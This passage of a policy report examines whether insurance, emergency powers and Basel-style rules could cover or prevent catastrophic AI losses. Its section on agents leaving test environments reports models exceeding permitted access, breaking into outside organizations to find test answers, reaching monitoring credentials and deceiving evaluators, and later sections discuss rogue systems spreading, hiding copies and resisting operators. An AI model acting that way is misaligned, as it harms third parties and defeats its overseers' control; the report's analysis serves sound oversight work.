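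*Dark Speculation* sets out the theory behind the proposal. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those known to God alone. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, so that analysts can begin to estimate them. The paper proposes a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and in which order.
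2. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate its probability and cost, while also keeping track of real events.
3. The agency combines their estimates, publishes them with the story and writes a new one.

In the paper's simplest model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one. If the number and the costs are independent, the expected total is the expected number multiplied by the average cost. The same calculation works for the Lloyd's payments scenario. Its three versions have a combined probability of 3.94 percent and an average cost of $3.5 trillion, so the expected cost is $138 billion, close to the published $140 billion. An analyst who counted only past events would put the expected cost at zero, because no such attack has happened.

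Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers separate from the underwriters. They expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, since a frightening story might turn out to be very unlikely. They admit that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which makes them harder to estimate than a bomb in one city. But they argue that insurers already know a good deal about the costs of cyberattacks and mass injuries, whatever the cause, and that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001.

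That reply is persuasive for outages and for attacks that leave insurers in business, but not for extinction. The full model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, and nobody has agreed on a finite price for the end of humanity. Carpenter and colleagues also value underwriters because they do this work with money at stake, but an underwriter who misjudged the risk of extinction would never have to pay a claim.

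### Why no backstop could cover the worst case

The argument that no financial backstop can exist for the worst AI catastrophes has six premises:

1. A financial backstop deals with a loss either by preventing it with a promise to pay or by paying for it afterward.
2. A promise to pay prevents only losses that people cause because they fear they will not be paid. Extinction and permanent loss of control are not losses of that kind.
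3. Paying afterward takes a payer that still has resources and the freedom to use them.
4. No government or other institution would be in that position after extinction or a permanent loss of control.
5. Paying afterward also takes survivors whom money could compensate for much of what they had lost, and there would be none.
6. AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind.

If all six are true, AI could cause a loss that no financial backstop can cover. But the argument does not rule out stopping a catastrophe before it becomes permanent.

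Trout supports premise 4 by remarking that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. He infers from this that one reason for a government to prepare for ordinary disasters, that it will have to pay for them, does not apply to extinction. Extinction would never appear in any budget, so a finance ministry that judged safety rules only by their effect on future spending would see no benefit in preventing it.

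Premise 5 gives a separate reason for the same conclusion. Even if a payer survived, it would need someone to compensate. Anyone who objects to the argument about payment therefore has to show both that someone could pay and that the payment would do some good.

The premises are most secure for extinction. If people survived under AI systems they could not overrule, some institutions might keep food, land or local authority and use them to relieve hardship. Premises 4 and 5 would then be partly false, although the relief would not restore human control.

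### Objections

Banking crises also do harm that money cannot undo. After 2008 some people who had lost jobs or homes killed themselves, and many others never had the careers they had expected. Governments did not compensate for most of the lost output either. If a bank rescue still counts as a backstop, perhaps a public backstop for AI catastrophes should not have to meet a higher standard.

This objection bears on premise 5 and correctly rules out a strict version in which a backstop must fully compensate every victim. Public support for the families of 3.4 million dead would be a real backstop, even though it could not replace the people they had lost. The premise requires only that money could make up for a good part of the loss. Bank rescues meet this condition because they leave most people alive, with savings they can use and a country that still works, but money could not make up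 for any of the loss from extinction.

States have outlasted terrible wars and plagues, which is a reason to doubt premise 4. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, yet kings continued to collect taxes. People can be compensated even after their state collapses. Germany's government fell in 1945, and the 1948 currency reform gave most savers only about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones. But in 1952 West Germany imposed a levy on surviving property, payable over up to thirty years, to help people who had lost theirs.

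The West German levy shows that a society can absorb an enormous loss. It supports the view that a public backstop could still help after an attack that killed millions. It is weaker evidence about permanent loss of control, because the war had ended and Germans could govern themselves again. The historical record is also biased because only survivors write history. *Dark Speculation* warns of a similar mistake, the assumption that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

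If the disaster is local, other countries could also be the payer that is missing according to premise 4. After an AI-assisted attack on one country's power grid, its neighbors could lend money and send engineers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points to the IMF and to the European Union's civil protection system, through which member states share emergency resources.

Help from abroad becomes less dependable as the damage spreads. In the Lloyd's payments scenario, more than two thirds of the loss falls outside the United States, on countries that might otherwise have helped it. Tran says catastrophic AI harms are beyond any single state's capacity and thinks rivalry over AI makes shared compensation hard to arrange, although a sudden emergency might briefly push governments to cooperate. Even without this rivalry, a worldwide loss of control would leave no unaffected country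 to ask for help.

Someone could accept all six premises and still think they matter little, since most AI harm may fall far short of the worst case. This objection concerns how much weight to give premise 6, which claims only that a worst-case catastrophe is possible. It is a good reason to build backstops for outages and attacks, because a city without power needs help whether or not a different disaster could destroy the world.

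But a rare disaster can still matter a great deal. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about $3,400 trillion. By that measure, a 1-in-24,000 chance of losing them all is as bad as the $140 billion expected loss from the payments scenario. This comparison applies the $10 million figure far beyond its normal use, and nobody knows whether the true chance is higher or lower. If it is much higher, the loss of all these lives, the one loss public money cannot absorb, could outweigh the rest.

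## Could emergency response do for AI what central banks do for banks?

A government that could not pay for a catastrophe might still be able to stop it. Roosevelt halted the bank run of March 1933 without giving anyone money. He closed the banks while Congress passed a law.

One argument for emergency response is that it could stop harm from spreading, as central bank lending can. The Atlanta Reserve Bank's loans in Mississippi in 1930 did good mainly by saving banks whose failure might have brought down others. Harm from AI can also spread, for example when a virus passes between people or an AI agent moves from one computer to the next. An agency that interrupts it early prevents most of the loss, so nobody has to compensate victims for that part. Emergency response can also save lives, which compensation cannot. If an engineered virus would have killed 3.4 million Americans and a quick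 response halved the toll, 1.7 million people would survive.

A central bank can lend within minutes, and a needless loan to a sound bank does little harm. The tools that might stop an AI disaster take longer to prepare, and several do damage even when officials use them correctly.

| Measure | What it needs in advance | How fast it works | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Legal power over the developer | Hours | Copies that other people already hold |
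| Cutting off computing power | Knowledge of where the model is running | Minutes, once someone has found it | Harm already done elsewhere |
| Isolating networks | Services that can run while disconnected | Minutes to days | Damage inside the isolated systems |
| Patching software | Early warning and staff to install repairs | Days to months | Thefts and break-ins before the repair |
| Vaccines | Research, factories and trial sites | Months | Deaths before vaccination |
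| Reserve systems | Separate, tested copies | Hours to weeks | Whatever changed after the last copy |

### Withdrawing a model

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly AI models can be withdrawn. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that Anthropic had disabled the models by the next day. Customers used the models over the internet and never held copies, so Anthropic only had to end the service.

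The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government's letter gave no details to show that the danger was greater. By July 1 the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 was widely available again, but only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5.

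The Commerce Department had used export controls, which are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, because it had no law written for dangerous models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Britain is less prepared. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a 2025 report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis.

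No emergency power can recall a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public on November 4, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If officials later found that the model could help someone build a weapon, Moonshot could take down its own copy and cloud companies could refuse to run it, but they could not delete the copies on private computers around the world.

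As a precaution before the release, Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. The reduction was modest, and people who have a model's weights can train it further.

### Cutting off computing power

A developer can shut down a model on its own computers without a government order. After a research prototype helped break into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which was possible because the company knew where the prototype was (OpenAI, 2026).

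If a model had copied itself to rented or stolen computers, someone would first have to find those computers. Frontier models need advanced chips, most of which are in large data centers, which narrows the search. But according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them. Some proposals would build a location check into each chip. Without one, officials would have to rely on cloud companies to identify the right customer, or shut down whole data centers, disrupting the hospitals and payment systems that use them.

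A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would not have helped with copies that had left the developer's control.

### Isolating networks

Disconnecting computers from one another can stop an attack from spreading, but it also stops the work they were doing. In May 2021 criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers feared a shortage and rushed to fill their tanks.

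Officials could isolate much more than one company. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks the possible measures by severity, from isolating particular systems, to dividing or shutting down networks, to cutting off electricity and industrial production. Gruetzemacher accepts that the last step would do catastrophic damage and reserves it for a threat to human existence.

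The American economy produces about $88 billion a day, so a week-long network shutdown that stopped a quarter of that production would cost about $150 billion. If the shutdown were certain to prevent a $10 trillion disaster, it would be worth ordering as long as the disaster was at least 1.5 percent likely. If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be 3 percent. Officials in a crisis would have no reliable way to tell 1 percent from 5 percent.

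Officials may give the order sooner if they know the government will compensate businesses for the interruption.

### Patching software

A software patch does the most good before anyone has used the flaw it repairs in an attack. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of five large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. This Anthropic model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave selected companies access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

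In April 2026 officials summoned bank chiefs, as they had during the panic of 2008, but offered them information instead of money. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The banks therefore left without knowing what their regulators expected of them. The article recommends that agencies decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and send a confidential summary to everyone who attends.

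A warning about a software flaw helps only if companies install the fix. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw behind WannaCry, a cyberattack that struck two months later. The attack still hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments.

AI could leave companies much less time than that. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from Canada's bank supervisor, warns that fixed patching schedules may be too slow for attacks that use frontier AI. It suggests that banks patch more often, divide their networks into segments and test their backups, but warns that frequent updates can themselves cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many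 machines by hand, and some airlines canceled flights for days.

### Vaccines and reserve systems

An engineered virus would keep spreading after officials had switched off every computer involved in making it. Covid-19 shows how long even a fast medical response can take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. By the time Americans outside the trials got their first doses that December, Covid-19 had killed about 300,000 Americans and 1.6 million people worldwide, by official counts.

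The US government budgeted about $18 billion for its vaccine program, less than half a percent of the $5 trillion it spent on the pandemic, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year of use, or nearly 20 million if deaths missing from the official counts are included. Vaccines have stronger evidence behind them than any other measure in the table, but they came too late for the people who died in 2020.

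The speed also depended on years of earlier research into related viruses and new kinds of vaccine. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for about forty years and still do not have one. Governments can stockpile vaccines against known threats, and the United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. People facing an unfamiliar virus would have to rely for months on masks, clean air and staying apart.

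Reserve systems can likewise keep a country running after a cyberattack. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire network to NotPetya in 2017, then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the attack, which left one intact copy of the records that control access to the network. Ukraine planned ahead. A week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, its parliament changed the law so that the government could move its data to cloud servers, including some abroad. Early in the war, a missile hit a government data center.

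### AI agents that left their test environments

Companies had to contain real AI agents in 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off when agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them with help from its own AI agents. The team knew an AI agent was responsible but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on July 21, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

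OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call investigated the alarm and let the test continue. On July 19 agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. A rescuer has to be unaffected by the failure, and this failure had reached the tools OpenAI would use to respond.

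The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three in which its models had broken into outside organizations, none of which had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests, the models were wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Older models carried on after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents using both companies' models had also taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation.

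In each of these incidents the agents stopped or people stopped them, so none was a loss of control in the sense used here. The developers could still turn off their own models, but detection failed, and an agent trying to hide would have been harder to detect than one trying to pass a test.

### Who would give the order?

AI has no equivalent of a central bank, with its staff, legal mandate and long practice in handling panics. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Publicly released model weights make detection harder, they add, because people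 can change and run a model unobserved.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise designed to see how officials might cope. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack and learned, about a week later in the scenario, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The players wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. Many thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They wished they had experts who could analyze an AI system quickly, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. Because the agents were everywhere from the start of the scenario, the exercise provides little evidence about how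 a response that begins earlier would work.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US government prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, as it does for terrorism and pandemics. A year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) still listed incident response among the capacities the government needed to build. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report incidents, but The Future Society points out that "reporting is not response" and says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

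Mehta would fill that gap with groups of government and outside experts, each responsible for one kind of threat. The groups would plan in advance when to isolate a network, cut off access or call in the National Security Council. He suggests that developers send their reports to two existing agencies. Neither agency can require these reports, so his system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

Other governments have also begun to plan. The British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside epidemics and natural disasters. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds China's preparations underdeveloped, and recommends that developers commit in advance to safety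 measures for each dangerous capability.

If an AI incident crossed borders, governments would need to trust one another's accounts of it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either side could use it to explain that an attack came from a runaway system and not from its own armed forces. Washington and Moscow created their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. But governments would share only what they were willing to admit. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that they also draft agreements before a crisis, as they have done in finance and arms control, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch.

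### If the system resists or spreads too fast

Emergency response can fail because people decide too slowly. Even after the one-day run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, officials had a weekend to arrange a rescue. Suppose an AI system were running on 10 computers and doubled that number every hour. After four hours it would be on 160, which a good security team might isolate. After 12 hours it would be on about 41,000, and after 24 hours, 168 million. No AI system has spread like this, and a frontier model would run out of suitable chips long before reaching that total. But if each step of the response takes a day of meetings, officials could be too late to contain even a much slower system.

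Automatic circuit-breakers would avoid the delay. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidental losses of control, such as AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise. American stock markets already have circuit-breakers that stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020.

When the earthquake struck in 2011, the running reactors at the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down automatically, as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then knocked out the cooling, and three cores melted. Switching off an AI system would likewise not stop a virus it had already helped someone release.

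A system that works against its operators is harder to stop because it can adapt to whatever they do. Responding to one calls for the most careful judgment, and Gruetzemacher wants people to authorize each escalation, but he acknowledges that some incidents may move faster than people can decide.

Containing the system temporarily would not be enough either, because it might leave dormant copies that restarted once the restrictions ended. Responders would have to remove every copy before lifting the restrictions. OpenAI has faced a small version of this problem. According to Axios, on the day agents entered OpenAI's internal systems, another model in a separate test gained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

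In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three last-resort options for stopping a rogue AI: a specialized AI system to hunt it down, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics. Each might fail, and each could itself do enormous damage.

Gruetzemacher hopes that strong preparations would also deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of success. This would be the closest thing to a bank guarantee, which can prevent a run just because people believe it. But nobody knows whether such a system would reason that way, and deterrence would not prevent accidents. The objection is strongest for a system that can outwit its opponents and has spread beyond their reach, because the losses might then be permanent. It is much weaker for agents like those of 2026, which people could still switch off.

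### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on controlling dangerous models and more on making society harder to damage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and fragile, because a single leak can defeat it. They would strengthen the defenses that attackers must get past with or without AI, such as secure software and protection against fraudulent email. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

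The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. The company used open-source AI models to contain and investigate the attack, so the openness that makes a dangerous model impossible to recall also helped defenders. But the attack began inside a developer's test environment and did not depend on businesses adopting the technology, so slow adoption gave nobody more time to prepare.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and he expects AI to make such accidents more common. A country that gained $500 billion a year from AI and lost $200 billion to accidents would do worse than one that gained $400 billion and lost $50 billion. Most of the incidents he has in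 mind fall well short of a national catastrophe, so this is an argument for preparing for frequent, survivable losses.

Gruetzemacher applies resilience to the extreme cases too. He proposes fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and requiring autonomous machines to receive authorization that software cannot forge. These precautions could make recovery possible, though very costly, where it would otherwise be impossible. He would also protect supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if people could survive it.

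People could still become so dependent on AI that they could not agree to switch it off, which Gruetzemacher counts as a form of loss of control. Governments came to protect large banks for a similar reason, because they feared the consequences of closing them. A hospital can stay partly independent of AI by keeping paper patient records and training staff to work from them, but it has to pay for this even in years when nothing goes wrong.

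## How should oversight change if nothing can absorb the worst AI losses?

Mehta's July 2026 paper adapts six mechanisms from the Basel III banking rules to AI. He concedes that there is no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending if a misaligned AI system spreads, and concludes that this "raises the stakes on the ex-ante machinery", meaning the checks made before an accident.

### Basel's rules without a central bank

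Mehta's plan covers models that developers use inside their own companies. These are often the most capable versions, and few rules apply to them before release.

| Basel III mechanism | What it does for banks | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Riskier lending requires more of the owners' money | Riskier models require more testing, audits and restrictions |
| Extra rules for the largest banks | Banks whose failure would spread hold more capital | Developers whose failure would spread face the strictest controls |
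| Counter-cyclical buffers | Requirements rise during credit booms | Controls tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows |
| Disclosure | Banks publish their risks and capital | Developers publish computing use, safety results and incident counts |
| Living wills | Banks plan how to close safely | Developers plan how to shut down a dangerous model |
| Technical expertise | Supervisors can check banks' figures | Regulators employ machine-learning experts to check developers' claims |

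The first row depends on three measures. One of them, compute at risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

compute at risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that cannot act on its own, to 1, for the most independent system in the industry. Reach, also scored from 0 to 1, is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect.

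Mehta's example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it can use many tools and work on long tasks but cannot release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15 because only about 400 researchers use it, although it writes to software that other systems depend on.

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. A developer that hides information therefore faces tighter rules.

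Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who lack independence or full access. The developer's own staff put in 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Outside contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32 because it had limited access. The total is 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent gets 0.62, below the required 0.75. All these thresholds are illustrative.

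Because of these results, the developer has to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to shared software, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

Mehta calls such measures buffers, but unlike a bank's capital, they cannot pay for losses. Testing may make an escape less likely, and network restrictions may limit the damage. But if the agent still escaped after 1,000 hours of testing and destroyed the records of fifty hospitals, neither measure could restore the records or compensate the hospitals.

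Because the formula multiplies by reach, it also gives a low score to a capable model in a sealed test environment. If the research agent had a reach of 0.01, its score would be 2.1 × 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of the strictest tier's threshold. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in a test environment. Mehta would set a minimum reach for the most capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. But during an escape, reach grows before anyone can tell the regulator, so the safeguard depends heavily on the minimum, which he describes only as small.

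Mehta admits to other weaknesses. Nobody can audit an AI model's capabilities the way an auditor checks that a bank's accounts balance, and no market constantly reprices an AI developer's risk as investors do a bank's. Developers could also improve their scores without becoming safer, much as banks have chosen favorable assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel rules address this by not letting those models reduce a bank's calculated risk below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI.

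The most serious objection he considers is that his ratios and tiers might look rigorous and so give false assurance. He replies that a pilot would test them first, with exercises such as a simulated theft from a developer. These exercises could show whether people respond faster under his system, but not whether a safety score of 0.75 makes a catastrophe rare.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Bank regulators have an official figure for the risk they accept. A bank's capital should cover a year's losses with 99.9 percent confidence, as the economist Zimper explains. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula for credit risk, in which approved banks can use their own risk estimates. Suppose a bank has lent to many large companies, each with a 1 percent chance of default. The formula assumes that borrowers tend to default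 in the same years, so the bank must be able to survive a year in which about 14 percent of the companies default.

Actual protection has been weaker. *99.9% – really?*, a study of the Basel II rules, points out that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be able to absorb losses. It estimates that this part had only a 95 to 99 percent chance of being enough, which would mean a typical bank could fail as often as once in twenty years.

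A failure rate of 0.1 percent a year is tolerable for banks because the FDIC, with the state behind it, can deal with the failures. If each of the 4,388 insured American institutions had that risk, four or five would fail in an average year.

Now suppose that five AI developers each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe that nobody could absorb. Over twenty years there are 100 chances for this to happen, one for each developer in each year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

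1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

This calculation shows the risk regulators would be accepting if they held AI developers to the banking standard. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows the true yearly risk. If each developer's yearly risk were 1 percent, the low end of the study's estimate for banks, the twenty-year chance would be 63 percent. To keep that chance down to 1 percent, each developer's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

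Independence means that we can learn nothing about other developers or later years from a catastrophe at one developer or from a safe year. The results change if this assumption or another is wrong.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Five developers, independent, 0.1% a year | 9.5% |
| Same, but all five fail in the same year or none does | 2.0% |
| Independent, but there are ten developers | 18% |
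| Five developers, independent, but the yearly risk doubles every five years | 31% |

Simultaneous failures are worse for banks, because a deposit insurance fund that could handle five failures over twenty years might not survive five in one week. But if a single AI catastrophe would be final, four more at the same time would add little harm, and if each developer's risk is unchanged, clustering makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens. As long as each of 100 developers has a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year cannot exceed 10 percent, the sum of their risks, however the failures are linked.

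The risk could rise, though, if developers made one another less safe. They might test less to keep up with a rival, or share a flaw that an attacker could use against all of them. Mehta wants a central body to look for these patterns, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that works at two companies. He also wants tighter controls across the industry when capabilities rise quickly.

No regulator could confirm from experience that a developer met the 0.1 percent standard. If five developers went twenty years without a catastrophe, regulators could rule out only a yearly risk above about 3 percent per developer, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out any risk above 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 safe developer-years, or 600 years for five developers. Regulators would have to judge the risk from tests and near misses instead.

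Society might still accept a 0.1 percent chance of some AI failures, such as a long cloud outage, because the government could pay for most of the damage. But the same general-purpose model might be able to cause both an outage and a permanent loss of control, which makes it hard to apply a different standard to each.

### Vetting by an industry-funded body

Hassabis's plan of July 14, 2026 would have AI companies pay for a standards body to test their models. Most of the body's board members would be independent of the companies. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would check whether a model could deceive people or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them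 to enter the American market.

The Treasury's version would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. Claims Journal reported that the funding, the kinds of tests and the SEC's exact role were still undecided that month.

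An industry body could start quickly and use experts and computers that the government lacks. SiliconANGLE reports that Hassabis expects private companies to supply most of both. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. However, it would depend on the companies it judged. An independent board would help, but the testers might still need a developer's staff to explain how its model worked.

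FINRA is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its mistakes usually cost people money. If a broker fails and customers' cash or securities are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, a fund that brokers pay into, replaces up to $500,000 per customer and can borrow from the Treasury. If an AI version of FINRA approved a model that later escaped control, no such fund would cover the losses.

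*DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (Semafor, 2026) reports that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. To prevent an irreparable loss, however, testers would have to find the danger while people could still stop the model. If vetting prevented nine in ten of the failures in the earlier calculation, the twenty-year chance would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent. But testing that begins 30 days before release might not prevent failures inside a developer's own systems, where the Hugging Face attack began.

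### Approval before release and limits on growth

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In the announcement of one of them, the SAFE AI Act, Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

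| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Yes |

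The SAFE AI Act addresses losses beyond repair most directly. Its tests would cover models that developers used only internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, could also limit how fast models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The argument for such limits is that supervisors need time to understand one generation of models before the next arrives, especially if AI systems are helping to build their successors.

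Regulators would first need a way to measure progress. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or the speed at which AI improves AI. Khan was examining OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, but the same gap would affect the SAFE AI Act. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release it without the evaluation if the evaluators missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore provide little protection. If approval were compulsory, as in the MONITOR Act, a staff shortage would delay releases instead.

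Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once. State laws could fill some of the gap, since none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden them. Khan warns that if Congress removes state rules before federal testing works, neither will protect the public.

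Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

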